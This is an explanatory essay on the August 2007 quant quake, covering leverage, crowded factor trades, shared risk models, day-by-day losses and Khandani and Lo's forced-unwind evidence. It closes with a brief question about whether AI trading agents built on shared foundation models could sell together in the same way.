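# The August 2007 quant quake as a precedent for AI agents built on shared models

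## Quantitative equity funds before August 2007

The quant quake was a run of sudden losses that hit quantitative equity funds in the week of 6 August 2007. These funds pick stocks with statistical models instead of studying companies one at a time. Many of them had seemed independent because they had separate owners and staff, and each firm wrote its own models and kept them secret. Yet they lost money together, while the wider stock market at first barely moved. The leading explanation is that they held similar positions and sold them at the same time. The episode is also a precedent for a newer worry, that AI programs trading on top of the same few models might do the same.

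### Long and short positions, leverage and price impact

An investor who buys a stock is "long" and gains when its price rises. To go "short", the investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return to the lender, which pays off if the price has fallen in the meantime. A market-neutral portfolio holds equal dollar amounts of both. If the whole market drops 5%, the shorts gain roughly what the longs lose, and the fund's result depends on whether the stocks it bought did better than the stocks it shorted. The cancelling is only rough. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, give the case of a fund that is long $100 million of stocks that swing more than the market and short $100 million of stocks that swing less. The dollars match, but the fund still rises and falls with the market. (Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo were at MIT, and Lo was also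 chief scientific officer of the investment firm AlphaSimplex. They worked from outside, without access to any affected fund's books.)

The difference in return between the long and short positions is usually small, so funds borrow to increase the return on their own capital. The leverage ratio is the sum of the long and short positions divided by that capital. For example, if a fund with $100 million long and $100 million short makes $2 million in a day, and it put up $100 million of its own, the minimum under US Regulation T, its return is 2%. A broker-dealer, which is subject to different rules, might hold the same positions with $25 million of capital. Its leverage ratio would be 8:1 and its return 8%.

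Losses grow in the same proportion, and they also raise leverage. Suppose the $25 million fund's longs lose $2.5 million and its shorts rise in price by $2.5 million. The positions still total $200 million, but capital has fallen to $20 million, so leverage has risen from 8:1 to 10:1 without any trades. To return to 8:1, the fund must close $40 million of positions, eight times what it lost. Cutting positions to reduce leverage is called deleveraging. A manager may choose to do it or may follow a risk rule, a preset instruction to cut positions when losses, volatility or leverage pass a threshold. The fund's lender may also force it with a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral after the assets behind the loan have lost value. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Fund Monitor*, a US government data service, margin calls make funds draw on their liquid assets,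 meaning those they can sell quickly. Exchange-traded shares are among the most liquid assets a fund can own.

Selling quickly has a cost, though, because a seller usually has to accept a lower price to find buyers for a large order. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price against the trader. Market makers keep price impact low by standing ready to buy and sell at any moment, and they earn the small difference between the price they pay and the price they charge.

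Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, measured price impact by estimating, for each stock in each month, how its daily return varied with the logarithm of the dollars traded that day, counted as positive when the price rose and negative when it fell. A steep slope means that a given amount of trading goes with a large price move. The average slope jumped in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and again in March 2000 and September 2001. It then fell, and at the beginning of 2007 US stocks were much easier to trade than they had been five years earlier. These estimates would have reassured a manager about how fast the fund could exit its positions, but they came from years in which sellers mostly acted separately. Khandani and Lo warn that past estimates of price impact stop being a good guide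 once a strategy is so popular that its own liquidation moves prices.

### A strategy that buys yesterday's losers

Khandani and Lo needed a stand-in for the funds' secret models, and they chose a very simple trading rule from the academic literature of 1990. Each day the trader buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. With N stocks, the formula for the position in each is

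position today = −(1/N) × (the stock's return yesterday − the average return of all N stocks yesterday)

The minus sign makes the strategy a bet on reversal. Because deviations from an average always sum to zero, the long and short positions are equal in dollar value. Only the proportions matter, so a trader can scale the portfolio up or down.

Here are four invented stocks whose average return yesterday was 1%, with the positions scaled to $100 on each side.

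| Stock | Return yesterday | Difference from average | Position | Return today | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +3% | short $75 | −1% | $0.75 |
| B | +2% | +1% | short $25 | 0% | $0 |
| C | +1% | 0% | none | 0% | $0 |
| D | −3% | −4% | long $100 | +2% | $2.00 |

The profit is $2.75, which is 2.75% on $100 of capital and 11% on $25. If every stock had done five percentage points worse today, the profit would still be $2.75, because gains on A and B would offset the extra $5 lost on D. The trader loses money if yesterday's moves continue. If A rises another 1% and D falls another 2%, the trader loses $2.75, or 11% of capital at 8:1 leverage, and because D is still the worst performer, a trader following the formula buys it again tomorrow.

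The rule can make money by supplying liquidity, the chance to trade at once. Suppose D fell because a pension fund wanted to sell a large block that afternoon and the price had to drop to attract enough buyers. A trader who buys at the lower price profits when it drifts back up the next day. Investors are, in Khandani and Lo's words, "implicitly paying a fee for this service". If D fell on genuine bad news and stays down, the trader loses, as market makers do when they deal with someone better informed. Across thousands of stocks, the fees should outweigh such losses. Khandani and Lo found support for this explanation when they held each day's positions for one to ten days between 1995 and 2007. The average return grew with the holding time, but by less and less, as it should if temporary price moves are reversing. The fee is probably not the only source of profit, since the rule also gains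 when one stock's move tends to precede another's.

The New York Stock Exchange's specialists and the dealers on NASDAQ had long been the official market makers, with a duty to keep markets orderly. Hedge funds began doing the same work in the decade before 2007. In 2001 US exchanges switched to prices in whole cents, and a fund that had needed to beat an official market maker's price by 12.5 cents a share could now beat it by one cent. The funds had no duty to keep trading and could stop without notice.

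The rule is a good measuring instrument because it loses money when many stocks keep moving the same way, for instance when someone is selling a big portfolio over several days. It earns a little on most days, but it lost badly in the second week of August 2007.

### Why separate funds held similar stocks

Most funds used richer models than this one, built from factors. A factor is a measurable trait of stocks that seems to go with higher or lower future returns. Khandani and Lo's second paper uses five of the best known. Three measure how cheap a stock is by comparing the company's book value (roughly, its assets minus its debts), earnings or cash flow with its stock market price. The other two are price momentum, which is the stock's return over the past year excluding the latest month, and earnings momentum, which compares the latest quarter's earnings with those of a year earlier. For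 each factor, Khandani and Lo built a portfolio by ranking the 1,500 or so companies in the S&P 1500 every month, buying the top tenth and shorting the bottom tenth.

Quantitative funds could pick the same stocks without copying each other. Khandani and Lo argue that managers who apply similar techniques to the same historical data will usually find the same anomalies, such as the tendency of cheap stocks and small companies to outperform. Academic journals had published most of these anomalies long before. Similar methods had also spread beyond hedge funds. "130/30" funds, which hold $130 of long positions and $30 of short positions for every $100 invested, were likely to short stocks for the same reasons as market-neutral funds. Traditional stock-pickers had also adopted factor-like screens for value and earnings quality.

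*Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management*, a 2008 industry survey from the CFA Institute Research Foundation, separates models that forecast returns from models that estimate risk, which shape a portfolio less directly, through limits and allocations. Managers made their own forecasts but often bought the risk model from a specialist firm, typically MSCI/BARRA, Northfield or APT. Software called an optimizer uses both to find the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and risk. Khandani and Lo thought that the widespread use of these risk models would "almost certainly" give their users common exposures.

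Whether a shared risk model makes managers' portfolios more alike depends on their forecasts. Lee, Ruban and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Manager Crowding and Portfolio Construction* at MSCI, which had a stake in the answer because it sells the Barra risk models. They created hypothetical pairs of managers and ran both members of each pair through the same risk model every month from 2002 to 2010. An optimizer leans toward whatever part of a forecast the risk model's factors do not explain, because the model assigns no shared risk to that part. In one pair, both managers favoured stocks with high earnings relative to price, a factor in the model, and each added a different private signal. The correlation between their holdings was 0.51 when they weighted stocks by their forecasts, and the shared risk model cut it to 0.12. The other pair differed on factors inside the model but had the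 same extra signal outside it, and the risk model raised their correlation from 0.49 to 0.96. These extreme cases were picked to make the mechanism visible. They show that two managers whose forecasts agree only moderately can end up with nearly identical portfolios, but not which case was more common in 2007.

PanAgora's *Quant Meltdown 10 Years Later* (2018) suggests that the portfolios of managers across the industry may have become extremely correlated even though their models were only loosely so. It attributes this to similar factors and a common method of portfolio construction. PanAgora is a quantitative investment manager recalling events it took part in, and outsiders could not inspect the portfolios, so its account is more a participant's recollection than a measurement of how correlated they were.

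### Shrinking profits and rising leverage

As more money went into the same opportunities, the opportunities shrank. In 1995, the rule of buying the previous day's losers returned an average of 1.38% a day on US stocks, or 345% over a year of 250 trading days. No one could have earned that, because the figure leaves out trading costs and assumes daily adjustments to positions in nearly 4,800 stocks with 1995 technology. By 2007 the daily average had fallen to 0.13%, and this decline is more informative than the size of the returns in any one year.

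Most of the return had always come from the smallest companies, which are the hardest to trade. In 1995 the rule made 3.57% a day among the smallest tenth of stocks and 0.04% among the largest tenth. *Reversals and the returns to liquidity provision* (Dai, Medhat and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes short-run reversals as fairly weak outside very small companies and much weaker since stocks began trading in cents. Khandani and Lo also attribute the decline to competition, better trading technology and calmer markets.

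Investors had got used to the old returns, and a manager could restore them by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo calculated the leverage needed to match the 1998 return in a given year. A portfolio without extra borrowing has a leverage ratio of 2:1, so the required ratio is 2 times the 1998 return divided by that year's return.

| Year | Average daily return | Leverage ratio needed to match 1998 |
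|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.00 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.56 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.52 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.04 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.40 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.76 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 8.96 |

The leverage ratio of almost 9:1 for 2007 was calculated for one simple trading rule, not taken from any fund's accounts. Khandani and Lo thought that ratios between 4:1 and 10:1 were quite common among quantitative market-neutral funds, with the fastest traders at the high end. Ang, Gorovyy and van Inwegen (2011), in *Hedge Fund Leverage*, found that hedge funds' leverage was already falling before the financial crisis began in mid-2007. Their finding covers hedge funds in general, so it is consistent with heavy borrowing by quantitative market-neutral funds, but it is evidence against the idea that all hedge funds were borrowing more.

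Traders who buy stocks that have dropped and sell stocks that have risen dampen price swings. The resulting low volatility made borrowing look safe, and managers used it to justify more leverage. Borrowing less than other funds was also unattractive. Khandani and Lo point out that even if all funds agreed to borrow less, each would have a reason to break the agreement and collect the higher return while the others held back.

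Meanwhile, investors kept adding money. The average fund in the two relevant categories of the TASS database (long/short equity and equity market-neutral) grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007, and total assets in the two categories passed $160 billion at the start of 2007. That total includes many stock-pickers who used no models. It omits several of the best-known quantitative managers, who did not report to TASS because reporting is voluntary and they chose not to. It also counts only investors' capital, and the funds used borrowed money to hold larger positions. Another $75 billion or so was in 130/30 funds. A trade is crowded when so many similar investors hold the same position that they cannot all leave it without moving the price. In Khandani and Lo's view, few people before August 2007 realised how crowded this trade had become.

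### The question for AI agents

The funds of 2007 shared data, published research and risk software. The AI agents that may succeed them could share much more. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, here mostly trades, with little or no human approval of each one. It runs on a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the basis for many applications. The agent's prompt is the text that gives the model its instructions and the information to carry them out. Two firms can therefore run agents with the same foundation model, similar prompts and the same risk rules without either knowing. There is evidence that AI models tend to make similar judgements, but the funds of 2007 show that this is only one form of similarity. Agents might reach similar judgements, hold similar positions whatever their judgements, or follow similar rules about when to sell,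 and the question is which of these similarities causes the damage.

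## The losses of 6 to 10 August 2007, day by day

### Credit trouble in June and July

The first hedge funds to collapse in the summer of 2007 held credit investments, rather than trading shares as the quantitative funds did. Defaults were rising on subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed in June. In July, Sowood Capital Management sold its portfolio to a rival, Citadel, after losing more than half its value. Countrywide Financial, the largest US home lender, was also in growing difficulty. Apart from the shares of financial companies, the stock market hardly reacted.

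In hindsight, ordinary shares showed some signs of strain. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange averaged a record 2.9 billion shares a day in the week of 23 July and 3.0 billion in the week after. Khandani and Lo found that their three cheap-stock portfolios lost value steadily through July, while their momentum portfolios gained. Price impact also rose. By their estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a stock's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. The dollar figures make the change look larger than it was, because the measure uses the logarithm of dollars traded and its slope was only one and a half times as steep.

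In *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* (2008), David Kane and Jeff Enos report that the market-neutral quantitative portfolio they ran had poor returns on its US stocks from as early as April. But funds often have a few bad months, and falling returns on cheap stocks are not enough to show that someone is selling. Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which ran one of the worst-hit funds, wrote afterwards that it was "not clear that there were any obvious early warning signs".

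The trouble was briefly visible on the morning of Wednesday 1 August. At 10:45am, two of Khandani and Lo's cheap-stock portfolios, which ranked companies by book value and by earnings, suddenly dropped, while their other three factor portfolios rose a little. Trading was back to normal by 11:30. All three cheap-stock portfolios fell over the next two days, and on Friday 3 August the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost 2.65%.

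### Monday to Friday

The table compares the S&P 500 with Khandani and Lo's test strategy of buying the previous day's losers and shorting its winners. The last column shows the strategy's return at 8:1 leverage, which is four times its return at 2:1.

| Date | S&P 500 | Test strategy | Test strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
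| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Prices were already behaving oddly during Monday's trading, though the day looks good in these figures. Khandani and Lo also ran a much faster version of the strategy. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of stocks that had fallen most in the previous five minutes and shorted the tenth that had risen most. On Monday it lost money for the first time in their sample. They date a second wave of selling to that day, from the market's opening until about 1pm.

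On Tuesday and Wednesday the test strategy lost money while the index rose, so the losses weren't visible in the main indexes. The fast strategy, which had earned an average of 0.05% on each five-minute trade the Wednesday before, now lost 0.19%. The momentum portfolios, unharmed the previous week, also began to fall sharply. At 8:1 leverage, the price momentum portfolio would have lost about 31% over Wednesday and Thursday. Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds acting as market makers began to withdraw on Wednesday, which would have left fewer buyers for what others were selling.

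On Thursday, the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds, and the European and US central banks put cash into the money markets. The S&P 500 fell almost 3%. The test strategy lost nearly as much as it had on Wednesday, when the index rose, so the market's direction cannot explain its losses.

Over the three days the strategy lost 6.85%. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 0.52%. By that measure, if each day's return is independent of the last, the three-day loss was a 7.6-standard-deviation event. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves. The strategy made money on all three days in the smallest tenth of companies by market value, but lost about 3.5% in the largest tenth and around 9% in some of the groups between them.

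On Friday the test strategy gained 5.92%, while the S&P 500 ended the day almost unchanged. All five factor portfolios recovered nearly everything they had lost since Monday morning. Kane and Enos think some quantitative managers recognised an exceptional chance to buy, but they give more weight to traditional stock-pickers, who had watched shares plunge or soar for no apparent reason. The press had linked the moves to quantitative funds, so these investors saw no need to hurry, but after two days the prices became too attractive to ignore.

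Weekly or monthly returns can hide the episode entirely. The test strategy's five daily returns add up to a loss of 0.43%, which is ordinary for a week, and the S&P 500 finished the week about 1.5% higher. IHS Markit's *Quantifying the Quant Crisis 5 years later* compared factor returns among large US companies in August 2007 with their historical range and found extreme values in the daily returns but not in the return for the whole month.

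Share volume peaked at an average of 3.6 billion a day in the week of 6 August. It was still 3.1 billion the following week, and then fell to 1.9 billion.

### What the funds reported

The test strategy is a simulation, and the funds published little. Most of the known figures for the funds come from letters and calls to investors that the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Khandani and Lo quote those reports.

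| Fund | Reported loss | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Technologies, "a key fund" | 8.7% | August, as reported on 10 August |
| Highbridge Statistical Opportunities | 18% | August, up to the 8th |
| Highbridge Statistical Market Neutral | 5.2% | August, up to the 8th |
| Tykhe Capital, largest fund | about 20% | August, as reported on 10 August |
| Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities | more than 30% | the week of 6 August, as reported on 14 August |

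These numbers can't be used to rank the funds. The Highbridge figures stop before Thursday, and reports published on 10 August could not include that day's rebound. Newspapers also had more reason to report large losses than small ones. The following week, the press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the industry's most consistently profitable quantitative funds. Investment banks that traded with their own money also lost. Bloomberg reported in November 2007 that Morgan Stanley's quantitative traders had lost $390 million in a single day in early August.

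Still, the simulated and reported losses were similar in size. From 1 to 8 August, the test strategy lost about 15% at 8:1 leverage, compared with 18% at Highbridge Statistical Opportunities. Highbridge's leverage is unknown, so the similarity may be partly luck. Highbridge's two funds also show how much results could differ within one firm.

Kane and Enos give a rare first-hand series of daily returns. From January 2005 to 7 August 2007, their portfolio's daily return averaged 0.036%, with a standard deviation of 0.228%. The portfolio then lost 4% on Wednesday 8 August and another 4% on Thursday 9 August, each more than six times as large as any daily move of the previous two and a half years. It recovered part of the loss on Friday 10 August and Monday 13 August. They also compared their returns with those of a hypothetical fund that bet on three-day price reversals. The correlation between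 the two was 18% from January through July 2007 and 84% in the first half of August. The 84% figure covers only eleven trading days and is mostly due to four of them, but on those four days an investor in both would have needed one to offset the other.

### Goldman's $3 billion

On Monday 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and outside investors were putting $3 billion into Global Equity Opportunities, a quantitative fund that held long and short positions in shares. The fund had been worth about $3.6 billion before the new money. The outside investors Goldman named were C.V. Starr & Co., Perry Capital and the billionaire Eli Broad. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *$3 billion is added to a Goldman Sachs hedge fund* (2007), Goldman itself supplied $2 billion, and the fund had lost about 28% in a few weeks, falling from roughly $5 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported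 a loss of "more than 30%" in one week, so the two reports cannot both be exact.

Goldman managed the fund but had not previously invested in it, as Euromoney's *Monday August 13* noted. In its statement, Goldman blamed "overlapping trades", higher volatility and higher correlations, and argued that market prices were below what the fundamentals justified. It had an interest in arguing this because it was looking for new investors. InvestmentNews' *Goldman cuts hedge fund fees* (2007) reported two days later that Goldman would drop the 2% management fee and halve the performance fee for new investors.

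The purchase did well at first, with the fund gaining 12% in the week after the announcement and its assets reaching $7.5 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007). If the $3 billion of new money earned that full return, it made about $360 million in a week. An earlier investor who had lost 28% and then gained 12% was still down about 19%. The test strategy lost a little that week, so it is a poor guide to the fund's recovery, although it matched the timing of the crash.

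### What it cost to sell before Friday

We can use Khandani and Lo's daily returns to calculate what a fund lost by selling too early. Suppose a fund ends Monday 6 August with $100 of capital and $800 of positions, then earns the test strategy's returns and resets its leverage to 8:1 each night. Its capital falls to $95.36 on Tuesday, $84.56 on Wednesday and $74.89 on Thursday. Friday's gain of 23.67% lifts it to $92.62, a loss of 7.4% over the four days. If the fund instead halves its positions on Thursday night, it earns only half of Friday's gain and ends with $83.75.

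| What the fund does | Capital on Thursday night | Capital on Friday night | Loss from Tuesday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $800 of positions throughout | $72.60 | $96.27 | 3.7% |
| Returns to 8:1 every night | $74.89 | $92.62 | 7.4% |
| Returns to 8:1, then halves its positions on Thursday night | $74.89 | $83.75 | 16.2% |
| Returns to 8:1, then closes everything on Thursday night | $74.89 | $74.89 | 25.1% |

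The first two rows differ because a fund that returns to 8:1 leverage after each loss is also selling. By Thursday night it has cut its positions by a quarter, from $800 to about $599, although its manager might sincerely describe this as holding on. The fund in the first row does not sell, but its leverage reaches 11:1 on Thursday night, which its lenders would have to accept.

Halving positions was defensible on the information available. If Friday had brought another loss of 11.43%, the fund that halved would have ended down 29% and the fund that stayed at 8:1 down 34%. Selling would then have saved about 4% of the original capital, but because of the rebound it cost about 9%. The calculation also overstates the sellers' results, because it assumes they could trade at Thursday's closing prices without moving them. A real fund that sold during Thursday would have got worse prices and pushed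 down those of anyone holding the same stocks.

### Who sold and who held

Many of the affected funds had cut their positions before Friday, according to Khandani and Lo, either by choice or because they had broken limits set by their lenders. Goldman said its own fund's response had been to "reduce risk and leverage". Managers who stayed fully invested had recovered most or all of their losses by Monday 13 August, but not every manager could stay invested. A portfolio of stocks with high book values, held at 8:1 leverage from the morning of 1 August, would already have lost 24% by the close on 7 August, before the two worst days for most other strategies. Traders with spare money did best. Following the test strategy's signals from Wednesday or Thursday and holding the positions for five days would have made them between 8% and 9% without extra borrowing.

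The best-documented decision to sell was at Renaissance Technologies, the firm of the mathematician Jim Simons. Its Medallion fund, one of the most successful in the industry, traded by computer model. Gregory Zuckerman describes the decision in his book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, summarised in Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019). Medallion and a second fund, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, were both losing heavily. Zuckerman writes that at a meeting on 6 August, Simons "was scared" and did not know whether the firm could survive much more. Although colleagues had doubts, Simons decided to keep selling shares until the market settled. When the funds became profitable again, some colleagues complained that the gains would have been larger if he had not overridden the trading system. Simons replied that he would "make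 the same decision again."

In another account, the sale never happened. According to a passage reproduced in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016), which relies on unnamed insiders, Renaissance's executives were about to reduce risk when prices recovered, and they concluded that they should not interfere with the models. The insiders put Medallion's loss at almost $1 billion within days, around a fifth of the fund, though Bloomberg's figure of about $6 billion in assets on 1 July would make it nearer a sixth. Zuckerman's version is more convincing on whether Simons sold, since he would hardly defend a decision he never carried out, but how much he sold remains unclear. In both accounts the fund recovered, and The Reformed Broker gives its 2007 return as 85.9%.

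Simons overrode the firm's trading system to make this decision. This matters for the comparison with AI agents because it means funds could sell at the same time without sharing a preset risk rule, if the same losses frightened their managers.

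## The forced-sale explanation and its evidence, 2007 to 2011

Fear helps explain why managers kept selling once they were losing money, but not why the losses began. Industry analysts offered an explanation within days. Matthew Rothman of the investment bank Lehman Brothers released a note on Thursday 9 August, while the losses were still growing. According to Khandani and Lo, he reported poor returns on well-known factors and blamed "a liquidity based deleveraging phenomena", meaning that funds were cutting positions faster than the market could absorb them. Goldman Sachs Asset Management published a similar explanation, with evidence from Japan, Britain and continental Europe that the selling went beyond US shares. Goldman had an interest in blaming the selling rather than its own models. In a later note, Rothman criticised the industry's risk models because their makers had not considered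 that quantitative managers might become numerous enough to harm one another, which he called "creating our own contagion".

### From one sale to many

In their 2007 study, Khandani and Lo developed this idea into what they named the "unwind hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a hedge fund or a bank's trading desk that runs several strategies loses money on mortgages or other credit. To meet a margin call or reduce its risk, it sells shares, which are easier to sell than mortgage securities. The timing fits, because managers usually need several business days after the end of a month to value their portfolios. The week of 6 August may have been when many of them first saw the full extent of their July losses.

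On Tuesday and Wednesday, the firm closes a large market-neutral portfolio in a hurry. Selling its longs pushes their prices down and buying back its shorts pushes theirs up, so every other fund with similar positions loses money. For example, if the firm was long stocks that were cheap relative to earnings and short stocks with low dividends, the cheap stocks fall, the low-dividend stocks rise, and anyone who made the same bets loses on both sides. The losers include 130/30 funds and some ordinary funds that choose stocks by the same traits.

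Before the market opens on Thursday, many of these funds cut their positions, by choice or because their losses have taken them past their lenders' limits. Each cut is prudent on its own, but together they cause another day of heavy losses. Khandani and Lo suspect that selling by ordinary stock funds also contributed to Thursday's fall in the S&P 500, though the news from BNP Paribas explains the fall at least as well. The selling ends by Thursday's close, and prices rebound on Friday.

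Khandani and Lo illustrate the mechanism with a deliberately senseless strategy. Every US share has an identification code called a CUSIP number. Suppose several large funds buy all the stocks with odd numbers and short all those with even numbers. If one of these funds has to close its positions quickly, odd-numbered stocks fall and even-numbered ones rise, and the other funds lose in proportion to the size and speed of the liquidation. A fund that owned only stocks with prime numbers would probably lose too, since nearly all primes are odd. Although no fund in this example has an opinion about any company, the others lose because their holdings overlap with those of the fund that is selling.

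### Signs of a forced sale

Khandani and Lo couldn't see anyone's trades, so they looked for price patterns that a forced sale would leave. One was that share indexes in the US and abroad rose on Tuesday and Wednesday while market-neutral strategies were losing heavily. A large ordinary fund selling its shares would have pushed the indexes down, but unwinding a long-short portfolio leaves them roughly unchanged because the fund sells some stocks while buying others. MIT Technology Review reported the same oddity in that summer's trading, as shares in financially strong companies with good prospects fell while shares in weak ones rose.

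The comparison with August 1998 is the study's closest thing to a control. Russia defaulted on government bonds on 17 August 1998, and four days later Long-Term Capital Management, which made heavily leveraged bets on bond prices, lost $550 million in one day. As in 2007, lenders made margin calls and funds dumped their holdings. Khandani and Lo ran their strategy of buying the previous day's losers through August and September 1998, and the turmoil had no discernible effect on its returns. Yet they later estimated that price impact in US shares rose sharply that autumn. So neither a credit crisis nor a market in which shares had become harder to trade was enough to make the strategy fail.

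Khandani and Lo suggest that three changes by 2007 may all have mattered. More firms ran credit and equity strategies together, more money was in quantitative equity strategies, and those strategies used more leverage. The first change has some separate support, because the returns of multi-strategy hedge funds moved more closely with those of equity funds after 1999 than in the 1990s. But two crises are too few to show how much each change contributed, or whether some other difference mattered.

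The sizes of the companies also fit the forced-sale explanation. Khandani and Lo divided about 3,600 US stocks into ten equal groups by market value. From 7 to 9 August, the strategy lost most in the third, fourth, fifth and eighth groups from the bottom, between 8.1% and 9.3% in each. The average company was worth $195 million in the third group and $2.1 billion in the eighth. Khandani and Lo argue that large funds would have concentrated on stocks like these, because the strategy made little among the biggest companies and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. The returns for 2006 support this only loosely. The strategy made between 0.05% and 0.11% a day in the four groups that later lost most, and lost slightly in the sixth and seventh, but it also made 0.06% a day in the ninth, which was not among the worst affected.

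Friday's rebound is the best evidence that the losses had little to do with the companies. Buyers demand a lower price from a large seller because the seller may know bad news about the stock. The price recovers if the seller only needed cash. If the August losses had come from bad news about the stocks or a lasting failure of the strategies, prices should have stayed where they were.

Khandani and Lo expected only a partial recovery, because some buyers would remain suspicious and the funds that had cut positions had less money to buy back in. They could not tell whether the rebound came from the end of the selling or from new investors looking for bargains. The rebound also doesn't show that the original sale was forced, because prices would rebound after a sale by a manager who had panicked too.

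### Looking for the sale in 805 million trades

The second study by Khandani and Lo, a working paper in 2008 and a journal article in 2011, tested whether the unusual trading was concentrated in stocks that quantitative funds would have held. For each trading day from January to November 2007, they gave each company in the S&P 1500 a rank from 1 to 10 on each of their five factors. They then fitted two equations across all the stocks:

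return = a + b₁ × rank on factor 1 + … + b₅ × rank on factor 5

turnover = c + d₁ × |rank on factor 1 − 5.5| + … + d₅ × |rank on factor 5 − 5.5|

Turnover is the number of shares traded that day divided by the number outstanding. The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. A fund that closes a factor portfolio sells the stocks ranked 10 and buys back those ranked 1, so turnover should rise with a stock's distance from the middle of the ranking. For example, if d₁ is 0.25 percentage points, a stock ranked 10 has turnover one percentage point higher than a stock ranked 6, other things being equal, because it is 4.5 steps from the middle rather than 0.5.

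Each equation also has an R-squared, the percentage of the differences between stocks that the factor ranks account for. If funds were closing factor portfolios, it should rise in both equations. The R-squared for turnover never reached 5% before July. It began climbing late that month, passed 10% in early August, and stayed above 5% from September to November. The R-squared for returns reached 13.9% on 8 August, its highest of the year. Khandani and Lo concluded that funds had begun closing factor portfolios in July and continued for months after the crisis.

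The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so high turnover in the highest- and lowest-ranked stocks could also come from investors opening factor positions. For July, prices are evidence of investors closing positions only in the three cheap-stock portfolios, which lost value while the two momentum portfolios gained. By the autumn, some of the trading may have come from funds rebuilding positions they had sold.

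To find out more precisely when the selling happened, Khandani and Lo used every trade in S&P 1500 stocks from 2 July to 28 September, about 805 million trades. They ran the five-minute version of their strategy on separate groups of stocks, sorted by size, by industry and by whether a stock was in the top or bottom tenth on a factor. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, so a loss in only one group suggests that large orders were arriving there.

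On 1 August, the simulated trading strategy lost money only among stocks with extreme ranks on book value or earnings momentum. On 6 August, it lost money in all five factor groups, by 0.03% to 0.08% per five-minute trade, compared with 0.01% for all stocks. The largest losses were among financial companies with extreme ranks on the same two factors. From these results and charts of the factor portfolios, Khandani and Lo inferred the times of the two waves of selling on 1 and 6 August.

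They also inferred the sellers' positions. If a factor portfolio fell during a wave, the sellers had probably been long that factor, and if it rose, they had probably been short.

| Factor | Sellers' position, 1 August | Sellers' position, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to price | long | long |
| Earnings relative to price | long | short |
| Cash flow relative to price | short | long |
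| Price momentum | short | long |
| Earnings momentum | short | short |

The two portfolios were on opposite sides of three of the five factors, so if the inference is right, they probably belonged to different sellers or to different strategies within one firm. A fund long on price momentum would have gained a little from the first sale and lost from the second. Khandani and Lo inferred these positions and times partly from the shapes of lines on a chart, so some may be wrong. Either way, the evidence doesn't show that every fund was selling the same standard portfolio.

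### Why the trades lost money at first and made it later

The strategy's returns also depended on how long a trader held each position. Khandani and Lo explain this with a model in which a stock's price moves for two main reasons. Some moves are temporary effects of one investor's buying or selling and fade over the following days. Others come from a common factor that affects many stocks at once, by different amounts, and may continue in the same direction. In simplified form, the strategy's expected profit after q days is proportional to

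(1 − θ^q)/2 − s × ρ(1 − ρ^q)/(1 − ρ)

The first part is the gain as temporary moves fade, where θ is the fraction of a move that remains after each day. The second part is the loss, or gain, from the common factor. Here ρ is the correlation between the common factor's move on one day and the next, and s reflects how large the common moves are and how differently stocks respond to them. With Khandani and Lo's illustrative values, θ = 0.5 and s = 3.125, the formula gives these profits:

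| Persistence of the common factor (ρ) | Held for 1 day | Held for 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | −0.30 |

With no persistence, the trader profits from the start. With a little, the trader loses at first but profits by holding on. With more, the trader loses whether or not they hold on. The actual returns look like the second case. Positions chosen from Monday 6 August's price moves lost 1.47% after one day and 1.75% after three, but gained 3.44% after five.

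Khandani and Lo call their model's values arbitrary, and they made the common factor large because they thought it had been large in August 2007. The match therefore shows that sustained selling of related stocks could produce the observed pattern, but it doesn't measure how much selling there was. The trend also fades gradually in the model, whereas most of the actual recovery came in one day.

### How much harder was it to trade?

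Trading became more expensive before the week of 6 August, which is why the selling probably began earlier. The comparison between a $5,000 trade on 26 July and a $353,000 trade on 2 July comes from an equation that Khandani and Lo fitted to the trades in each stock on each day:

return = constant + λ × (+1 for a purchase, −1 for a sale) × ln(dollars traded)

A trade counted as a purchase if the price had risen and as a sale if it had fallen. The coefficient λ measures price impact, and by 26 July its average across stocks was 1.5 times its 2 July level. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.52, and 1.5 times that is 12.78, the logarithm of about 353,000.

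The result depends on the unit of money. Counted in cents, with the same ratio of 1.5, a trade of 500,000 cents ($5,000) matches one of about 354 million cents ($3.5 million). The 50% rise in λ itself is safer to rely on. Khandani and Lo found it in small, medium-sized and large companies, and thought the most likely cause was that market makers had already taken on large positions from funds closing similar portfolios.

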